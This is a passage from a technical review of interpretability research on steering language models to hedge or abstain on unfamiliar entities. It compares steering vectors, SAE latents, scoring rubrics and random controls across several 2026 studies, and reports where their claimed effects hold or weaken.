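The same judge chose the questions and scored the steered answers, so the vector could capture some quirk of the judge instead of doubt. The researchers therefore built a second vector without the judge, choosing questions by how closely the model's answers resembled stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". On Llama-3.1-8B and TriviaQA, this vector also raised the judge's uncertainty scores. Using two other judge models gave similar directions in the middle and later layers. These checks make it unlikely that the direction depends on one judge.

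### Deciding when the model should hedge

Adding the same amount of the vector to every question would make the model hedge on answers it knows. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues set the strength separately for each question, using an estimate of how unsure the model is. The estimate is semantic uncertainty, the extent to which sampled answers disagree in meaning. They sample ten answers at a temperature of 1, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups:

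semantic uncertainty = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. The model's ten answers to a question about when McDonald's sold a million burgers fell into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 1.42. Dividing by 2.30 converts this to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

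The steering strength is the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

α = semantic uncertainty (scaled to 0–1) − verbal uncertainty

The researchers set α to zero if the gap is negative, and cap it at a maximum for each model. If the model's answers to the McDonald's question had a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, α would be 0.52. If the verbal uncertainty were already 0.8, α would be zero, so the model would get no steering. The researchers also steer only when a simple classifier that combines the two uncertainties flags the question as likely to produce a hallucination. They call the procedure mechanistic uncertainty calibration.

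The caps are 0.4 for Mistral, 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the larger caps would have no effect under the formula as printed. The researchers probably also rescaled the gap for these models, and anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.

Disagreement between samples is an imperfect sign of error. When asked to divide a third by a half, the model repeatedly answered 6, so its semantic uncertainty was zero and the method would not correct this confident mistake. When asked about the winner of the 2013 Grand National, the model named the right horse in its samples but gave different jockeys and winning times, which raised semantic uncertainty to 1.83. After steering, it no longer named the horse and said it lacked access to the information.

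### What the 29.6% measures

The table gives each model's average over the three datasets, as a percentage of all questions. "Hedged and wrong" is the paper's rate for all hallucinations minus its rate for confident ones.

| Model | Confident and wrong | Hedged and wrong, after steering | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
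| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

The number of confident wrong answers fell by 31%, 38%, 28% and 21%, a mean reduction of 29.6%. As a share of all questions, confident wrong answers fell from about 39% to 27%, or 12 percentage points.

Slightly more than half of that improvement came from abstention. Averaged over the four models, about 5.5 of the 12 points became hedged wrong answers. Total wrong answers fell by the other 6.5 points, while abstentions, which the paper calls refusals, rose by 8 points. The shift was largest for Mistral on PopQA, where confident errors fell from 58.2% to 26.7% and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. The paper presents its method as an alternative to abstention that expresses nuanced doubt in the answer. Qwen fits this description best, since most of its improvement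 came from hedging.

The share of correct answers fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. The largest fall on any one dataset was 3 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open. Hedged correct answers still count as correct, so these figures don't measure whether the models started hedging answers they got right. But the average verbal uncertainty of correct answers rose by no more than 0.04 in any model, which suggests that they didn't do so often. For most uses, removing 12 points of confident errors is worth losing about 1.5 points of correct answers.

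The starting figures for confident wrong answers may be slightly too high. Before steering, the researchers count every wrong answer as confident, on the grounds that the models rarely hedged without abstaining. After steering, they count only the wrong answers whose verbal uncertainty falls below a threshold. If some of the wrong answers before steering were already hedged, part of the reduction comes from this change in counting.

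### Using the direction on other datasets

The main results do not test whether the direction transfers, because the researchers computed it from the training questions of all three datasets together. They tested transfer separately, using a vector from TriviaQA alone to steer Llama-3.1-8B on the other two. They also tried random vectors at the same strengths. These are the rates of confident hallucination, in percent:

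| Test dataset | Unsteered | Random vector | TriviaQA vector | Vector from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | – | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

The TriviaQA vector lost nothing on NQ-Open and only 0.8 points of a 12.1-point reduction on PopQA. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't depend on the particular questions in TriviaQA. However, the other two datasets weren't completely held out, because the researchers chose the layers partly by where the directions from all three datasets agreed.

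The random vectors weaken the TriviaQA result because they produced 3.2 points of the 4.3-point reduction, or about three quarters. The remaining difference is 11 questions in a test set of 1,000, and could easily be noise. On NQ-Open and PopQA, random vectors produced only 36% and 40% of the reduction, so the direction clearly matters on those datasets. The change in counting might explain some of the random vectors' apparent effect, because it would lower the rate under any steering. Consistent with this, random vectors raised the verbal uncertainty of wrong answers by at most 0.02, whereas the real vector raised it by 0.05 on TriviaQA, 0.17 on NQ-Open and 0.12 on PopQA.

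Sampling ten answers to each question before steering takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried predicting both uncertainties from the activations at the end of the question. This version kept most of the benefit on NQ-Open (11.7 of 14.0 points), but only a third on PopQA and less than a quarter on TriviaQA. They describe these results as somewhat worse but comparable, which is too favourable for PopQA and TriviaQA.

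Set against the checks described earlier, the evidence looks like this:

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same datasets | Passed: confident errors fell for all four models on all three datasets |
| A new dataset of short factual questions | Passed, with hallucination rates for one model |
| Random vectors | Passed on NQ-Open and PopQA, unclear on TriviaQA |
| A plain instruction to hedge, without steering | Missing from the main results |
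| New wordings of the question or the instruction | Not tested |
| Other reasons for uncertainty, such as ambiguity | Not tested; the paper lists it as future work |
| Long answers | Not tested; the paper lists it as a limitation |
| Repeated runs with new sampling or extraction seeds | None reported, and no error bars |

The missing comparison with a prompt is the easiest of these gaps to fill, because the researchers had already written a prompt that asks the model to hedge when uncertain, and used it to build the vector. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much steering adds to the prompt. The lack of repeated runs matters less, because each test set has about 1,000 questions and most of the reductions are far too large to be sampling noise.

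### Later work on stated confidence

Models can also express confidence by rating it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) steered the ratings of the company's Gemma 3 27B model. The model received a question and its own earlier answer, then chose a confidence category such as "almost certain". Adding a high-confidence vector at the line break just after the answer raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence vector lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, and adding the vectors one token later had no effect. The researchers also used another model to check that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe", so the vectors could not have been picking up hedged wording. A model can evidently carry a signal for its confidence rating even when its answer contains no hedge.

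*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports the most direct cross-dataset test of such a method. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could answer a question, without answering it. Each question appeared with 11 different notes that nudged the model towards higher or lower ratings. The steering vector is the difference between activations for high and low ratings of the same question, averaged over questions. Comparing ratings of the same question removes the differences in topic and difficulty that may have affected Ji and colleagues' vector.

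Miao and Ungar computed a vector from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and used it on three datasets of other kinds. These are the mean ratings on TriviaQA, where a strength of 0.75 means adding a vector three quarters as long as a typical activation:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | Unsteered | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 24.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 41.0 | 85.0 |
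| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

The vector transferred well in Llama and Mistral but weakly in Qwen, whose rating moved by only 12 points across the whole range. In an experiment that did not restrict the vector to MATH, Qwen's rating on TriviaQA moved by 22 points, so the change of dataset may have about halved the effect. The same comparison isn't reliable for Llama, because its unsteered rating on TriviaQA was 48.1 in one experiment and 24.2 in the other.

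Steering can change a model's confidence rating without making it more accurate. Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to the direction that predicted whether the model would be correct, so steering along the first does little by itself to separate right answers from wrong ones. Like Ji and colleagues, they needed a second signal to set the steering strength for each question, and they used a linear predictor of accuracy trained on the activations. With it, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. They report these improvements only on MATH. On other datasets, they show that the vector can raise and lower confidence, but not that the full method improves calibration.

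They also tested vectors from base models on versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The vectors still changed the ratings. In Llama, for example, steering produced mean ratings from 11.4 to 95.8, compared with 87.8 without steering. A vector can therefore still work after the model it came from is trained further, at least in these three families.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared hedging, abstention and numerical ratings on the same set of puzzles. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not in the white one. The correct answer to whether the pencil is in the blue box is that it might be, but Qwen3-4B sometimes answers that it is. The researchers used a transcoder, a learned network similar to an SAE, to find 20 features that were active in uncertain cases and made words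 such as "might" more likely. Multiplying these features by 2.5 or more corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers.

They then used the same features on questions about whether an event was possible, such as chopping a carrot with a sword. On unlikely events, stronger edits produced steadily more doubt. On likely ones, the edits moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" but didn't change the "very certain" answers. They take this as confirmation of the linear dimension that Ji and colleagues found. The result supports the idea that a small part of a model's activations controls hedging in more than one setting, but it isn't a replication, because the model, the features and the kind of uncertainty were all different.

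The effect carried over much less when Mazzaccara and colleagues changed the answer format of the puzzles. Tripling the same 20 features turned 30 of 82 wrong committed answers into "I don't know". When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly gave the maximum on 241 puzzles, and the edit lowered the rating on just one of them. The model had put an average probability of 95% on the top score on those puzzles, and features that reliably produced the word "might" were too weak to change it.

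## A feature for unknown entities, re-tested

When asked about a name it doesn't recognise, a model can say so or invent an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found SAE latents that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. Steering with one of these latents made the chat version abstain on almost every question about an unknown player, film, song or city.

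Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on more questions with a stricter scoring rule. The effect shrank but remained large. They also tested whether the model relies on these latents when they aren't edited, and found little sign that it does, although several of their estimates are imprecise.

### Choosing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the model complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess a fact about a city it hasn't learned about, or have learned about a film but not the particular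 facts they asked for.

Using half of the entities, they recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. To find a latent that detects unknown entities, they computed:

separation score = share of unknown entities on which the latent is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A latent that is active on 60% of unknown films and 10% of known ones scores 0.5 on films, the difference between the two shares. For a latent that detects known entities, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers scored every latent on each of the four types separately and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. A latent that works very well on films but fails on cities therefore ranks below one that works moderately well on all four types. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

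This rule favours latents that generalise across the four types. But because the rule used all four types to choose the latents, good results on held-out players or songs are evidence only about new names of the same types. For detection, the researchers give some evidence about other types. They show the latents' activations on sentences about companies, landmarks and invented places, and judge the latents to be highly general.

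They also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of them and the known-entity latent on 6%. This is the expected pattern, but the unknown-entity latent missed nearly half of the songs. The latents might also only track how predictable the tokens in a name are, since famous names are easier to predict. But on ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the token was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, so predictability alone is a poor explanation.

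Che and Li measured the separation again on 800 test entities. In a random pair of one known and one unknown entity of the same type, the unknown-entity latent has a higher value on the unknown entity about 75% of the time, and the known-entity latent has a higher value on the known entity about 87% of the time.

### Steering and string matching

Gemma 2 2B comes in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which Google fine-tuned on data that includes examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues used latents from the base version's SAEs to steer the chat version on 100 test questions about unknown entities, such as "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" They added the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the few tokens that mark the end of the question. They used a validation set to choose strengths of 400 to 550,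 which make the added vector about twice as long as the activation vector it modifies.

A response counted as an abstention if it contained any of a list of common phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Steering raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered abstention slightly, although that latent is the better detector. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that in Llama the known-entity latent did not lower abstention.

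The paper prints the steered model's responses to one question at a range of strengths. The question is where the player Leo Barnhorst was born:

| Strength | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 200 | Has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | Couldn't find any information about a player of that name |
| 500 | Believes the question is about Barnhorst, "a professional soccer player" |
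| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 1,200 | The stray text "criminator:", then an apology for having no access to real-time information |

At 500, within the range the researchers used, the response gives neither a birthplace nor an admission of ignorance, and it misidentifies a basketball player as a footballer. At 1,200, the response opens with gibberish but contains a stock phrase, so a phrase search would count it as a normal abstention.

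The researchers also steered the model on a question about LeBron James, and it replied that it could not provide his birthplace. The edit evidently causes abstention whether or not the model could otherwise answer. Experiments that use only unknown entities, including Che and Li's repetition, measure the abstention rate but not the over-abstention rate.

### The same steering under a rubric

Che and Li steered the same chat model with the same latent at a strength of 400. They used 400 questions about unknown entities, 100 for each type. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, placed each response in one of six categories. Four are forms of abstention, which require that the response give no substantive answer. The other two are substantive answers, including hedged ones, and everything else.

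| Kind of abstention | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown or uncertain | 52 | 116 |
| The entity or premise is invalid | 43 | 105 |
| The model lacks access or ability | 29 | 79 |
| The model declines to answer | 8 | 16 |
| Total, out of 400 | 132 | 316 |

Steering raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%, or 46 points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). It turned 197 answers into abstentions and 13 abstentions into answers. All four kinds of abstention at least doubled, and their proportions barely changed, so steering mostly produced more of the same kinds of abstention the model already gave on such questions. The gain was 42 points for songs, 43 for cities, 47 for players and 52 for films.

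Che and Li then scored the same responses with the original string rule:

| Scoring rule | Unsteered | Steered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 130 (32.5%) | 369 (92.3%) | +59.8 |
| Six-category rubric | 132 (33.0%) | 316 (79.0%) | +46.0 |

The totals from string matching and the rubric differ by 2 responses without steering and by 53 with it. A researcher who compared them only on unsteered responses would have judged string matching good enough, and then overstated the effect by about 30%. Steering probably added stock phrases to responses that went on to answer the question. String matching counts these responses, but the rubric does not. Whatever the cause, the scoring error here depended on whether the model was steered.

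The rubric's labels agree well with human ones. Two people who didn't know which responses came from an edited model labelled 574 responses, and gave the same one of the six labels to 89% of them. The judge identified abstentions with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96), which is the average of the share of abstentions it found and the share of other responses it correctly excluded. If the judge erred equally often with and without steering, its mistakes would have reduced a true effect of about 52 points to the measured 46.

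The 0.94 may be slightly too high, because Che and Li used these 574 responses while developing the rubric. They fixed the rubric before generating the questions for their next experiment, which tests the latent at different values. Even if 0.94 is too high, an error large enough to account for the 46 points is very unlikely.

The steering effect therefore persisted with a larger set of questions and a strict rubric. The questions had the same form as the original ones and covered the same four types of entity, so this is generalisation to new questions within the same form.

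### Values inside and outside the natural range

A large edit can change behaviour whether or not the model normally uses the edited feature. Che and Li therefore compared the values that steering produces with those that occur on ordinary prompts. Before the SAE applies its cut-off for small values, a latent's value is:

p = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, and w and b are the weights the SAE uses to compute the latent. Adding α times the latent's decoder direction d raises p by α(w·d). For the unknown-entity latent, w·d is about 0.28, so a strength of 400 raises p by about 113.

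On unedited questions about unknown entities, the latent had a median value of 4.8, a 95th percentile of 15.8 and a maximum of 31.7. Steering raised the median to 117.8, nearly four times that maximum.

For their dose test, Che and Li drew another 400 questions about unknown entities and ran each one three times, once with the latent unchanged, once with it set to a high but natural value, and once with it set to the value that steering reaches. They edited the latent only at the last token of the entity's name.

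| Value of the latent | Abstentions, out of 400 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 (37.0%) | |
| 15.5, within the natural range | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, far beyond it | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

The natural value changed 30 responses, 18 towards abstention and 12 away from it, so it had no clear net effect. The extreme value raised abstention by 10.5 points more than the natural one (6.4 to 14.6).

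The difference in edit size could explain this contrast. Moving the latent from 4.8 to 15.5 is less than a tenth of the move from 4.8 to 117.8. If abstention rose in proportion to the edit, 12.0 points for the large edit would imply about 1.1 for the small one, close to the measured 1.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary variation in this latent, at this token, has little influence on abstention, but it gives no evidence that extreme values act on the model differently from ordinary ones.

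The extreme value also had a much smaller effect here than in the steering experiment, where abstention rose by 46 points. In both experiments, the latent reached the same value at the name. The main difference is that the steering experiment also edited the tokens after the name, so most of the published effect seems to depend on those later edits.

As a positive control, Che and Li looked for a direction that does change behaviour within its natural range. They computed a difference-of-means direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. At the last token of the prompt, they set the activation's position along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts. Refusals rose by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 held-out prompts, so a natural-sized edit at a single token can have a large effect in this model. The comparison with the latent is loose,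 though, because this edit was made at the end of the prompt instead of at the name, and the direction came from explicit instructions to refuse.

In the original study, Ferrando and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, using a gentler edit than in the steering experiment. At a strength of 100, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced later heads' attention to the name significantly more than nine of ten random latents did. By Che and Li's conversion, this edit raises the latent by about 28, near the top of its natural range. This result is therefore less open to the objection about extreme values, but it concerns attention, and a change in attention may not lead to abstention.

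### Copying values between questions

Setting a latent to a chosen number doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown entities the latent accounts for. Che and Li measured this by copying values from one question to another. They matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 of the same form about unknown ones. Without any edit, the model abstained on 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a difference of 41.

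In the installation test, they gave each known question the latent's value from its unknown partner. In the removal test, they did the reverse. If A is the number of abstentions, the two results are:

installation = [A(known question, unknown value) − A(known)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

removal = [A(unknown) − A(unknown question, known value)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

An installation score of 1 would mean the copied value makes the model abstain on known entities as often as on unknown ones. A removal score of 1 would mean removing the value eliminates the whole difference in abstention between known and unknown entities. Installing the unknown-entity latent raised abstentions on the known questions from 45 to 50, so the installation score is 5/41, or 0.12.

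| Latent | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

All four intervals include zero, and they are wide because the 148 pairs gave only 41 abstentions. Neither latent is likely to account for most of the difference, but the unknown-entity latent could still account for a third of it.

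A larger experiment gives clearer evidence about the known-entity latent. It used 500 pairs of names, each with a common and a rare name for the same thing. Che and Li give the example of the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Using the common name in the question raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. It also raised the latent's activation, which might be the cause of the better answers.

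When the researchers copied the entire activation vector from the common-name question into the rare-name one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, almost the full amount. When they copied only the latent's value, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The activations at that token evidently contain the information that improves the answer, but this latent supplies almost none of it. This experiment measured accuracy, so the latent could still affect abstention.

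### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

A single latent might fail these tests because the model represents familiarity across many latents. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests with difference-of-means directions for known and unknown entities, one in the same Gemma model and one in Llama.

They also added a third test, called rescue. They first edited an earlier layer so that unknown names looked more like known ones, which lowered abstention. With that edit still in place, they restored the direction's original value at the later layer and measured how much of the lost abstention came back:

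rescue = [A(early edit, value restored) − A(early edit)] / [A(unknown) − A(early edit)]

In Llama, for example, the early edit reduced abstentions on 400 unknown questions from 299 to 249. Restoring the direction raised them to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, so the score is 0.26.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
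| Llama direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Grammar features | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

The last row shows what a clear success looks like. It covers 147 features that track whether a subject is singular or plural in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and measures the model's preference for the matching verb. High scores are therefore possible, although 147 features at six layers are a much easier case than one latent at one layer. The scores also depend on how the researchers write the values into the model. A second method matched the requested values more exactly but lowered installation to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56.

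In Llama, setting the direction to its value for unknown entities raised abstentions on known questions from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 on unknown questions. An edit of natural size can therefore steer abstention strongly. But removing the direction on unknown questions only lowered abstentions from 299 to 287, presumably because other signals also make the model abstain.

Gemma showed the reverse. Removing the direction eliminated 61% of the difference, while installing it produced only 27%. Abstention in this model depends heavily on the direction at the name, but the direction can't produce the full behaviour alone. Removing the unknown-entity latent on the same 148 pairs eliminated only 7% of the difference. So Gemma seems to use information about familiarity at this token, and this latent captures little of it.

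A low removal score may understate a direction's importance, because later layers can compensate for an edit at one place. For example, removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity latent's direction, and report a large fall in abstention on unknown entities. Che and Li's removal test doesn't contradict this, because it covered only a single token. But deleting a direction everywhere also deletes whatever other features share part of it, and Ferrando and colleagues don't compare their result with the effect of deleting a random direction. The model may still use this direction somewhere, but the evidence that the latent's activation at the entity's name normally triggers abstention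 is weak.

None of this cancels the 46-point effect for someone who only wants more abstention on unfamiliar names, but it matters if they expect the vector to work elsewhere. If the latent were the model's normal signal for "I don't know this", we would have some reason to expect it to help with other unfamiliar things, such as medicines or laws. But steering may instead work because an edit twice the length of the original activation disturbs many later computations. In that case, success with players and films is a poor guide to medicines or laws. Either way, steering would need to be tested on those cases directly.

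### What greedy decoding leaves untested

Che and Li generated every response by greedy decoding (temperature zero), so their results don't measure variation between samples. Many chat systems sample their responses, and the steered abstention rate could be higher or lower in those systems.

Greedy decoding can hide a change in probability as well as exaggerate one. If copying the latent's value raised the chance of abstaining from 10% to 40% on every known question, the model would still answer all of them, and the installation score would be zero. The small effects within the natural range could therefore be underestimates or overestimates.

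One remedy is to measure the model's preference directly. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for ten models, just before the first token of the response. They took the model's raw score for the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that begins an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Measuring the margin's size would also reveal shifts too small to change a greedy response.

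Nguyen and colleagues also located the parts of each model that influence the margin. These parts made up a median of 5.2% of attention heads and other sublayers, and were spread over many layers. Nguyen and colleagues did not study SAE latents, but if the decision depends on so many parts, that would help explain why copying one value at one token has so little effect.

A first-token margin can't replace a strict rubric, because a response may begin as an abstention and still end with an answer. Che and Li's copying and rescue experiments could also miss later answers, because they cut each response off after 32 tokens. Taking several longer samples per question and scoring them with the same rubric would catch these answers and also measure the variation between samples, which is currently missing.

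## More or fewer abstentions without better calibration

A strict rubric and a large sample can show that steering changed how often a model abstains, but not whether the change was an improvement. When a model stops abstaining on a question, it might give a correct answer it had been withholding or invent an answer. Telling these apart requires checking the answers as well as counting the abstentions. In two studies from 2026, edits based on good detectors of unknown entities made the model's answers worse.

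### A large effect that made answers worse

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, for latents like those of Ferrando and colleagues. He aimed to improve what he calls refusal calibration, which roughly means abstaining on unknown entities and answering about known ones. This is a looser sense of calibration than the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

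The best single latent distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). This means that, given a random known entity and a random unknown one, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, reached an AUROC of 0.887. But steering with the latent alone did not improve refusal calibration.

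Vicentino then ablated 200 latents together, which means removing their contribution to the activations. They made up 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from the effect of ablating random latents, far beyond any usual threshold for significance. To see what had changed, Vicentino used Claude as a judge of whether the answers were correct. These are the results for known entities:

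| Outcome | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists mostly of abstentions. If so, over-abstention fell by 7 points, which would look like progress in a study that only counted abstentions. However, the audit found no accompanying gain in correct answers.

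The size of the harm is less certain. The percentages would fit a sample of several hundred questions, but also one as small as 13, with wrong answers rising from 8 to 10 and correct answers falling from 1 to 0. With only 13 questions, the change could easily be noise, though there would still be no sign of improvement.

Vicentino concludes that the latents form a "hallucination-induction circuit". A simpler explanation is that the ablation removed information the model needs to recall facts about an entity, so it guessed even more often. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

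### What a random control can rule out

The comparison with random latents produces a score of this kind:

z = (effect of the chosen set − mean effect of random sets) / standard deviation across random sets

Suppose ablating random sets leaves the abstention rate unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and ablating the chosen set lowers it by 12 points. Then z is −6 whether the lost abstentions became correct answers or invented ones, because z is calculated only from abstention rates.

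A large z is still useful evidence that removing 200 random latents probably would not have had the same effect. Vicentino contrasts the result with earlier work that ablated much larger sets, where the random control cancelled out the apparent effect. But an effect specific to the chosen latents can be harmful, so Vicentino calls significance against random latents necessary but not sufficient evidence of a calibration mechanism.

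The control can also be too easy to beat. Most SAE latents are inactive on any given token, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Random sets drawn from the whole dictionary may therefore have almost no effect, which would make the standard deviation small and z large. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAE features on multiple-choice questions, uses a stricter control that draws random features only from those active in the same run. In one comparison, the effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases for selected features, only slightly more than the 46.6% for random active ones.

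### Detecting an invented entity and acting on it

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model that Ferrando and colleagues had steered. It distinguishes a detection direction, along which activations for invented and real entities lie at different positions, from an intervention direction, which makes the model abstain when added to its activations.

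They built one detection direction from data, as a difference of means between questions about invented and real entities. They built another from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the final activations makes that token more likely. The researchers picked words that tend to open cautious answers, averaged their vectors, and subtracted the average for words that open confident ones. They built the intervention direction in the same way:

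| Hand-picked direction | Words it favours | Words it disfavours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Intervention | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones. The invented names, such as Norlandia, were clearly fictional.

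Steering with the data-driven detection direction reduced abstention and increased fabrication. The hand-picked direction did better. At a strength of 15, it cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented entities, with no needless abstentions on 50 questions about real ones. It is not very surprising that this direction worked, since it was made partly from words like "Unfortunately".

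### What the angle explains

Galeone and colleagues measure how closely two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine with the intervention direction was 0.12 (an angle of about 83°) for the hand-picked detection direction and −0.06 for the data-driven one.

Adding a vector of length 15 moves the activations along the intervention direction by 15 times the cosine between the two. Adding the hand-picked detection direction at that length therefore moves them by 1.8, and adding the data-driven one moves them by −0.9, which is slightly away from abstention.

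The researchers also examined which words each direction promotes. The words promoted by the data-driven direction had no clear common meaning, and the researchers think this direction captured differences in how the questions were structured. They report that the detection direction made "fictional" less likely and "The", a common start to an invented answer, more likely. This is presumably the data-driven direction, because the hand-picked one is built to make "The" less likely.

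They also found that the detection signal had little influence on the output. Near the end of the model, "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia", had a probability of about 99%, and removing the detection signal barely changed this. They attribute this high probability to a mechanism that copies the entity's name. The copying may explain why the signal has so little effect, but it doesn't explain the fabrication, because it was even stronger for real entities and an honest reply could also begin with "Norlandia".

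Galeone and colleagues treat the small positive cosine as a stable feature of language models because it fell between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four chat models they measured. But much of this agreement may come from the choice of words, since they used the same word lists for every model and the lists overlap. "I" is on the favoured side of both lists, "The" is on the disfavoured side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

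A small cosine doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to steer either, as Galeone and colleagues found in a test on output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma wrapped it in unwanted formatting marks. A direction built from the output weights both detected and removed this behaviour, even though its cosine with a difference-of-means direction for the same behaviour was close to zero.

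Some detectors can also steer abstention. Itai and colleagues raised abstention with vectors computed from ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and Ferrando and colleagues raised it with a latent that detects unknown names. Galeone and colleagues multiplied the value of a different latent by up to 50 without changing Gemma's abstention. That latent was at layer 22 of 26, so few later layers could respond to the change. The layer and the kind of edit may matter as much as the angle, so a good detector is a reasonable candidate for steering, but its effect needs to be tested separately.

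### Rotating the direction

As a partial fix, Galeone and colleagues mixed the two hand-picked directions:

v(θ) = cos θ · d + sin θ · r

Here d is the detection direction and r is the part of the intervention direction at right angles to d. At 15°, v is 0.97d + 0.26r, and its cosine with the intervention direction rises from 0.12 to 0.37.

They chose the angle using a tuning set of 20 questions about invented entities and 20 about real ones. The model abstained on 12 of the invented-entity questions without steering. With a steering strength of 15, it abstained on 17 with no rotation (0°), 18 at 15°, and 16 to 18 at larger angles. The results at different angles differ by at most two questions, so the tuning set gives almost no reason to prefer 15° to no rotation.

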